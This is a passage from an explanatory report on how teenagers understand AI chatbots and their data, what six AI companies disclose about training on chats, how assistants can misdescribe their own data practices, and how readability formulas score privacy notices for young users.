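There is much less research on how teenagers understand data privacy than on how they think chatbots work. *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025) found that adolescents had their own ideas about which data are sensitive, and that the type of recording an AI system made affected how they felt about privacy. The researchers thought it "highly likely" that these adolescents were unaware of many other risks, including what AI could infer from their data.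 The study didn't measure this, and the researchers based their judgment on how little people in general know about privacy.

When children do hold something back, they may be thinking only about the chatbot and not the company behind it. About half of the pupils whom Vahedian Movahed and Martin surveyed wouldn't tell the chatbot a secret or ask it for advice. One said, "this is AI and I don't trust it", and another found the app untrustworthy and weird. Both were judging the chatbot as a confidant, and neither mentioned a company that might store the secret, although the request for permission on the girl's screen would come from that company.

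The teenagers on Reddit did think about who controls their information, and Zhu found that posts about personal control and safety made up a growing share of the discussion. Much of it concerned other people's behavior. One student objected to a teacher who had put the student's photo into an image generator without asking, and another wanted their parents to stop feeding family photos into AI systems. The words that distinguished these posts included "deepfake", "face" and "nudes". A teenager can feel strongly about consent to the use of her face without seeing that a request to use her homework chats for training is also a question of consent.

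Young people are more familiar with the idea that AI is trained on chats. Most of those in the Common Sense Media survey knew about it, and a 10-year-old who tried the grid puzzles with Dangol and colleagues said that AI would learn from his and other people's answers. They are more likely to misunderstand what "learn" means. A teacher who learns something from a pupil usually remembers the pupil, but training adjusts a model using text from huge numbers of people. An assistant remembers a particular user through its memory feature. A teenager who confuses the two may expect that deleting a chat will undo the training, or she may refuse training because she thinks the assistant will otherwise bring up her best friend next week. It is unclear how many teenagers make this mistake.

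The better evidence on beliefs about data storage and sharing is about adults. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. They were often unaware of what happened to their data or had mistaken ideas about it, and they gave extensive personal details to get personalized answers. A teenager asking about a fight with her mother has the same reason to go into detail. Knowing that information is sensitive doesn't necessarily stop people from sharing it. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet many had discussed their health, money or legal problems with ChatGPT.

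None of these studies compares younger and older teenagers' ideas about data. Dangol and colleagues come closest, finding that older children mention training data more often, but that finding is about AI in general, not the children's own chats.

### Trust, and how well teenagers think they understand AI

Bickham and colleagues surveyed teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, and more than two-thirds in each country described a chatbot they often used as accurate or logical. They were rating a product they used at least once a week, so the survey leaves out anyone who gave up on chatbots because of bad answers. In the United States, 44% often or almost always compared a chatbot's information with other sources, as did 50% in Brazil but only 26% in France.

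Teenagers can keep trusting a chatbot after it gives them bad answers. For *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Qiu, Lin and colleagues surveyed 152 students in Shanghai, with an average age of 16, and interviewed 15 of them. Fourteen of the 15 had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references for an essay, but most of them rarely stopped using the chatbot. One said that if she was unsure about a question and chose B, and the chatbot said D, she would "definitely believe it".

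Qiu and colleagues describe the students' trust as relatively high, but the survey scores look closer to neutral. The trust scale has 12 statements, each rated from 1 to 5, so totals range from 12 to 60, with a midpoint of 36. The average was 36.2. The interviews are a better guide to what this trust is like. The students mostly used chatbots for schoolwork and trusted them as tools, and one objected to the phrase "tries its best" because it made the chatbot sound too human. A student like that may need help judging when a chatbot is likely to be wrong more than reminders that it is a machine.

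Some of the pupils who tried the dinosaur chatbot tested it with questions they already knew the answers to, such as how big a T. rex is, and trusted it more when it got them right. This test is sensible but limited, because a 12-year-old mostly knows common facts, which are also the ones a chatbot is most likely to get right. One of the Shanghai students noticed that answers about less common topics in Chinese literature and history were often distorted or made up.

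Young people may also have doubts they don't express. When secondary school students in *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026) commented on using ChatGPT, only one mentioned that it hallucinated, or made something up. The others may have trusted it, or may just have commented on something else. *Almighty ChatGPT?* (2026), a study of gifted secondary school students, cites earlier research indicating that some young people may even think generative AI knows everything.

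Teenagers' ratings of their own knowledge are a poor guide to what they need explained. Qiu and colleagues concluded from their interviews that teenagers tend to overestimate how well they understand AI. In their survey, students who scored higher on AI literacy did not clearly trust chatbots more or less than the others. One reason might be that the questionnaire partly measured confidence, with statements such as "I believe I can master the knowledge and skills related to AI." About 40% of the younger children at the outreach day rated their familiarity with AI as high or very high, while a third of the whole group explained its abilities by saying roughly that it is smart.

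Having had lessons on AI doesn't show that a young person understands it, either. Most of the American and Brazilian teenagers surveyed by Bickham and colleagues said they had received some instruction on how AI works, but the survey didn't test what they had learned. If the girl sees the question "Do you understand how this works?" on her screen, she may honestly answer yes while holding any of the beliefs below.

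### Misconceptions and the facts that correct them

The evidence is much stronger for some of these beliefs than for others. What a company can truthfully say about storing or sharing data depends on its own practices.

| Belief | Evidence | What the explanation has to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up every answer, like a search engine. | Children compared it to Google in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*; Swedish upper-secondary students first used it that way (Rörström). | It composes answers from patterns it learned in training. Sometimes it also searches the web. |
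| People have programmed the answers or the rules into it. | About a third of children in grades 3 to 8 gave explanations of this kind (Dangol and colleagues). | Nobody wrote the reply beforehand, and even the developers can't be sure what it will be. |
| It is an AI, so it must be smart and right. | About a third of the same children, but none after grade 6. Trust in its accuracy remains common among teenagers (Bickham and colleagues). | It can be wrong while sounding certain, especially about less common topics. |
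| It likes me, or gets annoyed with me. | Individual posts by teenagers (Zhu) and many of the studies in the review by Jayathilake and Ma. Many of these young people also know it is a machine. | It can write a caring sentence without caring, and the sentence is not a promise to keep a secret. |
| What I tell it stays between us. | Indirect for teenagers: some pupils would tell it a secret (Vahedian Movahed and Martin). Adult women were often mistaken about data practices. | A company receives the chat. Who can read it, how long the company keeps it and which other firms get it. |
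| I have only given away what I typed. | Weak: researchers think adolescents probably overlook inferences, but haven't measured it. | Her chats can reveal things that she never wrote down. |
| If it learns from my chats, it will remember me. | Not measured in these studies. | Training and memory are separate uses of her chats, and what turning each one off would change. |

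## What the assistant should say, and whether it can say it truthfully

The answer to "What happens to my chats?" depends on the company, and it may also depend on whether the account belongs to a teenager or an adult. Before an explanation can be written simply for a young user, someone has to find out the facts about that user's account, which is hard even for specialists.

### What six companies disclose about chats

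In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University tried to establish these facts for the largest American chatbots. They studied six developers that together had, by some estimates, nearly 90% of the US market: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study left out Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters.

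The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected whatever the sign-up screens, chat window and settings linked to. This gave them 28 documents, whose contents they sorted by topic, such as how long a company keeps chats. A second person checked each part of the work. They did it all by hand because they worried a language model would make things up.

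All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Four appeared to include children's chats, but the evidence differs from company to company:

- Google stated that it trains on data from 13- to 18-year-olds, but only if they opt in.
- Meta and OpenAI didn't address the question. Both accept users from the age of 13, so King and colleagues inferred that they probably train on teenagers' chats by default.
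- Amazon didn't address it either, and the paper contradicts itself on whether Amazon accepts teenagers at all. According to the text it does, and according to a table it doesn't.

One company trained on teenagers' chats with their permission, and two or three hadn't ruled it out. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic didn't accept anyone under 18, but it didn't verify ages when people signed up.

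None of the policies explained how the company stores chats before training, or when, if ever, it separates them from the user's identity. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers before training. Much of what the companies did disclose appeared only in help pages or notices for particular products, so a 14-year-old could read the whole main privacy policy and still miss it. The researchers had to read six documents to work out OpenAI's practices.

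A study like this can only show what companies wrote, not what they did with anyone's chats.

### What the rules for teenagers are now

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood in November 2026, lists the default settings for a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's. The setting that allows training on chats is on. Memory is also on, except in some regions.

The parent can turn either of them off, but the teenager can't change settings that the parent manages. If the girl had a linked ChatGPT account and wanted to stop the training, she would have to persuade her parent or unlink the accounts, and unlinking sends the parent a notice. The controls exist to protect her, but here they take away a choice that an adult user has. When she turns 18 she gets control of her settings, but they don't change automatically, so training stays on until she turns it off.

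The name of OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", doesn't help her much because it describes a benefit and leaves out the training. King and colleagues criticize this wording for making people feel guilty about refusing. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states plainly that ChatGPT trains on people's conversations unless they opt out. But it also tells users that sharing content makes the models "better at solving your specific problems". A teenager who already confuses training with memory could easily take that to mean ChatGPT will get to know her.

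The answer also depends on the type of account. OpenAI doesn't train on chats from its business products by default. If the girl's mother asks ChatGPT at work whether it trains on her chats, the true answer may be no, even though it is yes for her daughter.

A young user should also know that telling an assistant her age can have consequences. OpenAI moves users who give an age between 13 and 17 into its teen version. Particle News' *OpenAI tightens teen rules for ChatGPT and tests age prediction* reports that Anthropic flags chats in which users say they are under 18 and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors.

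The findings on Google, Meta and Microsoft are from 2025 and may be out of date. Several companies changed their policies while King and colleagues were still working. In September 2025, Anthropic switched from asking users' permission for training to letting them opt out.

### What to tell her about her data

A minimum explanation would answer six questions. The examples show why a sentence that is true of one product can't simply be copied into another.

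| Her question | What the answer has to include | Why the details matter |
|---|---|---|
| What do you keep? | Words, photos, files and voice recordings, plus anything the memory feature stores | Google and OpenAI reported that they may train on uploaded files. Microsoft excluded them (King and colleagues). |
| For how long? | The usual period and the exceptions | Google's default was 18 months, but three years for chats that a human reviewer had seen (King and colleagues). |
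| Who can read it? | Employees, contractors, and anyone who gets a shared link | Contractors working for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users (King and colleagues). |
| Do you train on it? | Yes or no for her account, whether that includes old chats, and who controls the switch | For a linked teen account, the parent controls it (OpenAI). |
| Could you tell anyone? | What triggers an alert, who gets it and how much they learn | A parent may learn what kind of danger she seems to be in, but doesn't get the chat (OpenAI). |
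| What happens if I delete it? | What disappears, what the company keeps, and what happens to trained models | Turning off ChatGPT's Health feature deletes synced health data but leaves the chats (OpenAI). |

Alerts need the most careful explanation. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent when trained reviewers find a serious self-harm concern or possible signs of disordered eating. It may also notify the parent when it closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that information may also go to emergency responders, and HealthDay's *OpenAI launches teen safe ChatGPT with parental controls* (2025) reports that the company can involve law enforcement in rare cases.

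OpenAI also warns that these alerts aren't real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. A teenager could therefore be wrong to think that nobody will ever find out what she writes, or to expect that somebody will come because she wrote it. The second mistake could be more dangerous, so the explanation should tell her to contact a person if she needs help.

Deletion is also easy to misunderstand. When she deletes a chat, it disappears from her list, but King and colleagues found that every company appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Deleting the chat also doesn't remove it from a model the company has already trained, because training spreads each text's influence across the whole model and nobody can practically isolate what one chat contributed. Models sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data, and it is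 hard to estimate how likely this is for her chat. An honest explanation might read: "If you turn training off, we won't use your chats for new models. We can't remove them from models we have already trained."

### What to tell her about the assistant

A young user should know that the assistant is an AI, that no person is writing the replies, and which company runs it. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), which sets out the rules the company would like European governments to adopt, lists beliefs about AI that children shouldn't form, including that it is conscious, a friend or a trusted human authority figure. The last is the easiest to overlook, because a teenager can know that she is talking to a machine and still trust its answers as much as a doctor's.

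OpenAI wants the law to require companies to make clear to teenagers that they are talking to an AI. Its blueprint does not propose a similar requirement to tell teenagers whether companies train on their chats.

A description of the assistant's limits should cover at least these points:

- It can invent facts. A made-up quotation may look exactly like a real one, so "check important information" is less useful than "check that this book exists before you cite it".
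- It may be missing context. If she describes a fight with her mother, the assistant has only her side of it. It may also lose track of what she wrote earlier. In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI explains that ChatGPT cuts conversations that grow too long, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. The girl might mention at the start of an evening that her teacher doesn't accept websites as sources, then get a list of websites two hours later. A warning would be most useful when the cut happens.
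- It has no professional standing and no human duties. A school counselor has training, works under rules about confidentiality, and is responsible for following up. If the girl tells the assistant that she isn't safe at home and then stops writing, nobody has a professional duty to ask why. A company's alert system may catch some cases, but that doesn't make the assistant a counselor.

### What young people ask for

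Young adults want some of the same information. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) reports on online workshops with 32 young Australians about a mental health chatbot. The 19 who reported their ages were between 18 and 30, so they don't represent 14-year-olds well. Participants wanted to be told, when they first started using the chatbot, how it would use and store their data, what evidence it relied on and how it reached its conclusions.

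Some participants worried that a chatbot could be too open. If it told someone that her mental health was likely to get worse, she might lose hope and stop using the service. Most still thought it was wrong to withhold information. One said she would be annoyed to discover that clinicians had a view she couldn't see.

The wish to see how the chatbot reasons is hard to satisfy completely. According to the Model Spec, some of OpenAI's models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and users see a summary at most. OpenAI hides the reasoning partly to keep it from competitors. If the girl asks "how did you work that out?", a truthful assistant can give her a summary and its sources, but it shouldn't call this its complete reasoning.

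Adults also feel that companies tell them too little. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people in several countries, including 250 ordinary users of generative AI. Only 28% of these users thought current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of the people who build AI products. Both groups cared most about accuracy and privacy, so the gap doesn't seem to come from different priorities. Smith and colleagues suspect that builders have more say over which information companies provide. This is one reason to ask teenagers what belongs on the list before writing it.

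### What developers promise, and what they measure

OpenAI added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds to its Model Spec in December 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first, to encourage real-world support, to treat "teens like teens", and to be transparent "by setting clear expectations". Only the last concerns self-disclosure. According to the summary in eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should adapt its language to teenagers and be clearer about what it can do.

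The rules became more specific in August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rules out romantic language for users under 18. ChatGPT also shouldn't encourage them to depend on it emotionally or suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to "develop a relationship" with the model.

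These describe what OpenAI wants, and the Model Spec says the company's released models don't fully follow it yet. OpenAI has started publishing test results for users under 18, but the areas it lists are self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. A model could do well in all of them and still falsely tell a teenager that nobody can read her chats.

The other companies' commitments mostly don't concern how an assistant explains itself. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes temporary measures at Meta, which planned to train its models to avoid flirting with minors or describing self-harm to them. Those measures restrict what the assistant talks about. Anthropic's main rule for teenagers is that they can't have an account. Google's opt-in and Microsoft's exclusion of minors, as King and colleagues reported them, concern training on user data. Both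 may protect a teenager better than a well-worded disclosure. Microsoft's rule, for example, works even if she never reads anything.

### Why an assistant can be wrong about itself

If the girl asks the assistant "Do you train on my chats?" instead of looking at the settings, it may give a clear, friendly and false answer, for several reasons. She would naturally assume that it knows.

First, the model's training data may be older than the company's current rules. Web pages from the summer of 2025, for example, would have described Anthropic as training on chats only with permission, which was no longer true by that autumn.

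The model also can't see her settings unless they appear in the list of messages it works from. The Model Spec explains that this list can include messages from the company that the user doesn't see, such as an instruction to follow the under-18 principles. If the list contains nothing about her training switch, the model can't tell whether the switch is on.

A missing fact doesn't stop the model from producing a likely-sounding answer, and what usually follows a question about privacy is reassurance.

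Published tests of how accurately assistants describe their own data practices are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025). Researchers gave a language model the privacy policies of companies such as TikTok and PayPal and had it answer questions about them. That should be easier than answering from memory, but the model still made mistakes. The researchers counted 12 answers that were too euphemistic, 12 that left out information, 8 that were too generic and 5 that contained invented information. When asked where data would go, the model answered that TikTok shared it mainly within the company and with "trusted" recipients. When asked whether PayPal collected only the data it needed, the model first said no and then described measures to collect only necessary data.

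These counts show what kinds of mistakes to look for, but not how often a teenager would encounter them, and newer models may make fewer. Vague and incomplete answers were much more common than made-up ones, so a test that only checks for false statements would miss most of the mistakes.

### Giving the assistant the right answer

A company can do a lot to prevent such mistakes:

1. It writes a fact sheet with an answer to every question in the checklist for each type of account. One employee is responsible for keeping it current, and nobody changes a data practice without changing the sheet.
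2. When a user asks about the product, the software adds the sheet to the model's list of messages. A system message is a good place for it, because under OpenAI's rules it takes priority over anything the user types.
3. The software looks up her settings and adds them too: "Age 14. Training on. Memory off. Linked to a parent." OpenAI already offers something similar, since teenagers can ask ChatGPT which parental controls apply to their account.
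4. The assistant answers only from the sheet and the settings. If neither contains the answer, it replies, "I don't know. Here is where to check," and links to a page that does.
5. Before release, testers ask the questions a teenager would ask, from accounts with different settings, and compare the replies with the sheet. They count vague and incomplete answers as failures. They repeat the test whenever the model or the sheet changes.

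The fourth step is probably the hardest. In the privacy policy study, the model made some of its mistakes because it had received an incomplete copy of the policy. It told the user that there were "no clear details" about security measures, when the details might have been in the missing part. Similarly, if the fact sheet doesn't mention contractors, the assistant might tell the girl that no contractors read her chats.

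For answers where a mistake would do the most harm, such as an explanation of who gets an alert, the company could display a fixed sentence that the model can't rephrase. The sentence might fit a young user's question a little awkwardly, but a lawyer and a child psychologist could check it in advance.

None of this works if the company won't say definitely what it does. Companies often write in their privacy policies that they "may" use chats for training, which could mean anything from never to always. In the fact sheet, they would have to write "We train on your chats unless you turn this off" instead, and some may not want to be so clear.

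### When a simple sentence becomes false

A teenager needs short sentences, but shortening an explanation can take out the part that made it true.

"I don't remember you" is false if memory is on. If memory is off, it is true of the assistant but misleading about the company, which may still have all of the user's chats. It could also suggest that the assistant has forgotten what the user wrote ten minutes ago in the same chat. A better version is: "Memory is off, so I won't use this chat in later ones. The company still keeps a copy until you delete it, and sometimes longer."

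"Your chats are private" is worse, because it could mean many things. On ChatGPT, a linked parent can't open a teenager's chats, which may be all the teenager wants to know. But reviewers may read some of them, the parent may get an alert, and anyone who picks up the teenager's unlocked phone can read all of them. King and colleagues describe how OpenAI let search engines list chats that users had shared with others, until a public backlash made it stop.

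Other companies may get her data too. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) summarizes earlier audits in which only 5.8% of add-ons for custom versions of ChatGPT disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies. It also cites an audit that found AI browser extensions sending people's prompts to outside tracking companies. If she has installed an extension that the assistant doesn't know about, the assistant can't promise that the extension keeps her chats private. It could say: "Your parents can't open your chats from their account. Some people at the company can read them, and if you seem to be in serious danger, your parents may get an alert."

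An assistant that says "I have no feelings" claims more than its company can show. The company can be certain that the assistant is a computer program and that no person is typing, but there is no agreed test for whether a program feels anything. OpenAI's rule that ChatGPT shouldn't imply that it has feelings is easier to defend, because ChatGPT can follow it without saying whether it has feelings.

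But a long answer about the uncertainty could leave a lonely 14-year-old thinking that the assistant might love her. It would be better to start with what is certain and matters to her: "I'm an AI, not a person. If I write 'I missed you', please don't take it as a sign that I feel something for you."

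## Readability: the formulas, the scores and what they miss

Once a company has a truthful answer to the girl's questions, it still has to word it so that she can read it. The usual check is a readability formula, which turns a few counts from a text, such as syllables per word, into a score. The score is often a grade level, meaning the US school year whose pupils should manage the text. A 14-year-old is normally in eighth or ninth grade, and a score of 13 or more means college.

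### Three formulas and where their numbers come from

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is probably the one that people meet most often:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Words divided by sentences is the average sentence length. Each extra word per sentence raises the grade by 0.39, so going from 10 words to 20 adds almost four grades. Syllables divided by words is the average word length. Its multiplier is much larger because this average only ranges from 1 to a little over 2 in most prose. One extra syllable for every ten words adds 1.18 grades. The 15.59 only shifts the result onto the scale of school years.

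These numbers come from the US Navy, which wanted to know whether its recruits could read its manuals. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 enlisted sailors a standard reading test and tested their understanding of 18 passages from Navy training manuals. They used the results to assign each passage the reading grade needed to understand it, then found the numbers that best reproduced those grades from the counts. A "grade 8" score therefore compares a privacy notice with manuals that adult sailors read in the 1970s.

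SMOG, short for Simple Measure of Gobbledygook, counts only words of three or more syllables. According to a guide from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the user of a long document takes ten sentences from the start, ten from the middle and ten from the end. In the simplest version, the user counts the long words in those 30 sentences, takes the square root and adds 3, so 49 long words would give 7 + 3, or grade 10. G. Harry McLaughlin, who published SMOG in 1969, calibrated it on readers who had fully understood the test passages. Its predictions have a standard error of about 1.5 grades.

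The Dale-Chall formula judges word difficulty by a list instead of by syllables. The list has 3,000 words that American fourth graders reliably understood, and every other word counts as difficult. In its best-known form, the score is 0.1579 times the percentage of difficult words, plus 0.0496 times the average sentence length, plus 3.6365 if more than 5% of the words are difficult. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall fitted the original version to schoolchildren's results on test passages. They set a passage's grade at the reading level of a pupil who could answer half the questions about it.

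So the same grade can mean quite different amounts of understanding, depending on the formula. A SMOG score of 8 predicts that an eighth-grade reader will understand the whole text, while a Dale-Chall score at the same level predicts only that she will answer about half the questions about it correctly. Understanding half of a request for permission is of little use to her if she misses the part about who can read her chats.

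### Three ways to word one request

Here are three invented notices that the girl might see on her screen.

**A:** "Conversational content may be utilized to improve our models unless you disable this functionality."

**B:** "We may use your chats to train our AI. You can turn this off."

**C:** "If you say yes, we keep your chats and use them to build new versions of this AI. Workers may read some of them. If you say no, the AI still works."

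| Notice | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Words of three or more syllables | Flesch-Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 1 | 30 | 4 | 15.2 |
| B | 14 | 2 | 15 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | 32 | 3 | 36 | 0 | 1.8 |

Notice A averages 14 words per sentence and 2.14 syllables per word (30 ÷ 14). Its score is 5.46 + 25.29 − 15.59, or about 15.2, which corresponds to the third year of college.

B has the same number of words as A but scores more than 15 grades lower. About 12.6 of those grades come from the shorter words and only 2.7 from the shorter sentences. B is clearly better than A, and the formula ranks them correctly. But a score of −0.2 would put B around kindergarten level, and hardly any kindergartner could say what it means. The sailors' manuals had nothing this simple in them, so B is far outside the range for which Kincaid and colleagues fitted the formula.

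B also scores about two grades easier than C, mostly because C opens with an 18-word sentence. But the reader learns much more from C. She learns that the company keeps her chats, that people may read some of them, and that she can refuse without losing the assistant. She also gets a rough idea of why the company wants the chats. B leaves all of this out. B does include one fact that C lacks, that she can turn the practice off later. A good notice would need that too, so adding "You can change your mind later" to C would be worthwhile whatever the effect on its score.

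SMOG gives B and C the same score, grade 3, because neither has a word of three or more syllables and the formula reduces to 3 plus the square root of zero.

Readability formulas treat "train" as easy because it has one syllable and is on the Dale-Chall list of words that fourth graders know. But they know it from railways, dogs and football practice, and those meanings don't help them understand what a company does with a chat. "AI" isn't on the list, so it counts as difficult, although the girl has heard it every day for years and is more likely to misunderstand "train". "Build new versions of this AI" is longer than "train our AI" and makes C's score slightly worse, but it gives her something to picture.

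### Why a short notice has no stable score

In a text of 14 words, each extra syllable raises the grade by 0.84. Some people pronounce "our" with two syllables, and counting it that way raises A's grade from 15.2 to 16.0. Replacing "functionality" with "feature" lowers A's grade from 15.2 to 12.6, although the rest of the sentence is just as unclear. Replacing the period in the middle of B with a semicolon raises its grade from −0.2 to 2.5 without changing any words.

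The other formulas have the same problem. SMOG's procedure assumes 30 sentences, and A has one. A's score of about 14 comes from multiplying its four long words by 30, as if the company had written the same sentence 30 times. With Dale-Chall, one difficult word in B makes up 7% of the text, which is above the 5% threshold, and raises the score from 0.3 to 5.1.

A gap of 15 grades, like the one between A and B, remains after any of these changes, but the two-grade gap between B and C doesn't, so their scores aren't a good basis for choosing between them. A company would get a more stable score by combining all its sign-up screens and help texts for teenagers into one document. In a text of 2,900 words, one extra syllable changes the grade by 0.004. The average can still hide one terrible sentence, such as the one about training.

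### What published policies score

Full privacy policies are long enough to give a fairly stable readability score, and researchers have scored many of them. In *Privacy Policies for Apps Targeted Toward Youth*, Das and colleagues (2018) examined 64 policies of popular apps from 2016. They started with the 1,200 top-ranked apps in the Apple and Google stores and excluded those for purposes such as shopping, dating and pregnancy. The remaining apps still ranged from children's games to Gmail, Netflix and Grand Theft Auto. Of the 99 apps they checked, 24 had no privacy policy.

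Das and colleagues averaged the scores from Flesch-Kincaid, SMOG and Gunning Fog, which combines sentence length with the share of long words. The average policy scored at grade 12.8, roughly the first year of college. None scored below grade 8, which they give as the reading level of the average American adult. The easiest policy, at 8.5, was for the game Papa's Freezeria To Go, and the hardest, at 17.1, was for a building game based on Disney's *Frozen*. They also cite a set of privacy standards for health technology that recommends grade 12 or lower, which is still several years above the level of most 14-year-olds.

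Their results also show that the formulas can give the same text quite different grades. The *Frozen* policy scored 15 on SMOG, 16.8 on Flesch-Kincaid and 19.4 on Gunning Fog. SMOG is said to give higher grades than Flesch-Kincaid, and Das and colleagues repeat this, but in their own table SMOG gives the lower grade for almost every app. This may be because of how the online calculator counts. Whatever the reason, a company can sometimes get a better score by switching formulas.

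Short policies weren't reliably easier to read. The one for Plague Inc, another game, had only 140 words, compared with an average of 2,425, and still scored 12.4. Across the sample, length and grade were only weakly related, and the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

AI companies' privacy policies are even harder to read. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 past and current versions from nine AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, up to August 2025. It excludes Google's and Meta's main policies because they cover each company's whole business. The average version had 3,346 words, which takes about 17 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. xAI's policies were the longest, averaging 5,646 words, while OpenAI's averaged 2,797.

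The median Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025. Earlier research put the median for software in general at 13.2 in 2019 and 11.9 in 2000. These figures come from different years as well as different kinds of company, so they can't show that AI itself makes policies harder to read. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) found that privacy policies in general also became longer and harder to read between 1996 and 2021, especially after new privacy regulations took effect. Euronews (2026) reported on a Harvard analysis of policies from 2016 to 2025, which found that about 86% now require college-level reading.

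Tao and colleagues also looked for vague words such as "might" and "sometimes". About 75% of the sentences in the 2025 policies contained at least one, compared with 72% in an earlier study of other software. The 75% figure partly reflects sentence length, because longer sentences have more chances to contain such a word. The researchers also noticed a conflict between precision and readability. When a company adds technical terms and extra description to make a policy less vague, the grade level goes up. A score for the main policy also leaves out the help pages and separate notices that a reader would need for the details.

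For teenagers, the closest study is *Do Teens Understand What They're Agreeing to on Insta, TikTok, and X* (Muguiro, Méndez-Suárez and colleagues, 2026), which compared the policies of Meta, TikTok and X with developmental norms for 13- to 17-year-olds. The companies had moved toward simpler, more standard disclosures and covered much the same topics, but their policies still required college-level reading and had too many difficult words for the age group. Muguiro and colleagues think a single written policy can't be both legally complete and comprehensible to a teenager. They call for either redesigning the policies for minors or reconsidering the minimum age for digital consent.

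The question in their title is about teenagers' understanding, but they measured the wording. An Australian report, *Did we really consent to this?*, surveyed 400 people aged 16 and 17, and only 7% were confident in their understanding. The report also rated the terms of ten apps popular with young people, and nine required university-level reading. On average, the terms would have taken an hour and 46 minutes to read.

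The girl will probably never open the policy, so its reading grade matters less to her than the wording on her screen. The grade does matter when the screen leaves something out, because a company can't reasonably expect a 14-year-old to find the missing fact in a document written for a college junior.

### What the formulas leave out

The formula doesn't account for word order or truth. Reversing the word order in each sentence of notice C leaves its grade at 1.8, even though the notice then begins "AI this of versions new build to them use". "We never read your chats" scores as very easy to read even if the company's staff read chats every day.

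Writing to the formula can even make a notice worse. C's first sentence is long, and an editor could split it: "If you say yes, we keep your chats. We use them to build new versions of this AI." This lowers the grade from 1.8 to 0.8. But it is no longer clear that the "if" also covers using the chats, so the girl could think the company does that whatever she answers. The longer sentence connected the two parts. Linguists call this connection coherence, and it often depends on words that make sentences longer, such as "because", "unless" and "if".

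Readers also have to infer things that a notice doesn't state. In B, "You can turn this off" comes straight after "our AI", so "this" might mean the training or the whole assistant. Less obviously, "If you say yes, we keep your chats" in C suggests that the company won't keep them if she says no. If it keeps a copy for safety checks either way, the sentence misleads her, even though every word in it has one syllable. The writer has to check what a sensible reader will conclude from the notice, as well as whether each sentence is true.

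How much she can infer depends on what she already knows. A student who has trained a small language model in class, as students did in Pope and Tedre's study, could fill in most of what B leaves out. Another girl of the same age and reading ability might get almost nothing from it. The score is the same for both because it depends only on the text.

The counts also miss some of what makes sentences in the text hard to read. Samples and Ireland (2023) trace part of the difficulty of platforms' terms to noun phrases inside other noun phrases and to complicated verb structures. "The data use opt-out page link" has no word longer than two syllables, but a reader has to work out how the words relate and may give up before she understands the phrase.

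Layout doesn't affect the score either. The same words get the same grade in pale gray type above a bright button as on an uncluttered page with headings. The formulas also assume a reader who is trying. The sailors were taking a test, but the girl wants the screen to go away. According to Social Media Lab's *I Have Read and Agreed to the Terms…*, most users who skipped the terms of social media platforms said they did so because the documents were too long and complex. Text with a lower grade could help with the complexity, but only if she starts reading it.

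*Reading Between the Lines* (Applied Social Media Lab, Harvard, 2026) points out that a short, simple document can still give a platform sweeping, one-sided authority. B comes close to this, because "We may use your chats to train our AI" sets no limit on which chats, for how long or who gets to see them. Each limit would add words, usually to the same sentence, so the broadest permission tends to get the best readability score.

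The Navy eventually lost some faith in readability formulas. Later research for it concluded that neither the formulas nor rules for readable writing were effective at controlling how hard a text was to understand. The formulas are still useful as a warning. A score of 15, like A's, is enough reason to rewrite a notice for teenagers without testing it on them first. A score of 2 is much weaker evidence that a notice is easy to understand, because it rules out little besides long words and long sentences.

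### Filling in missing words

A cloze test gets its measurement from readers. The tester removes words at regular intervals, typically every fifth one, and readers try to put them back. The score is the share of gaps they fill correctly. Notice C would look like this:

"If you say yes, ___ keep your chats and ___ them to build new ___ of this AI. Workers ___ read some of them. ___ you say no, the ___ still works."

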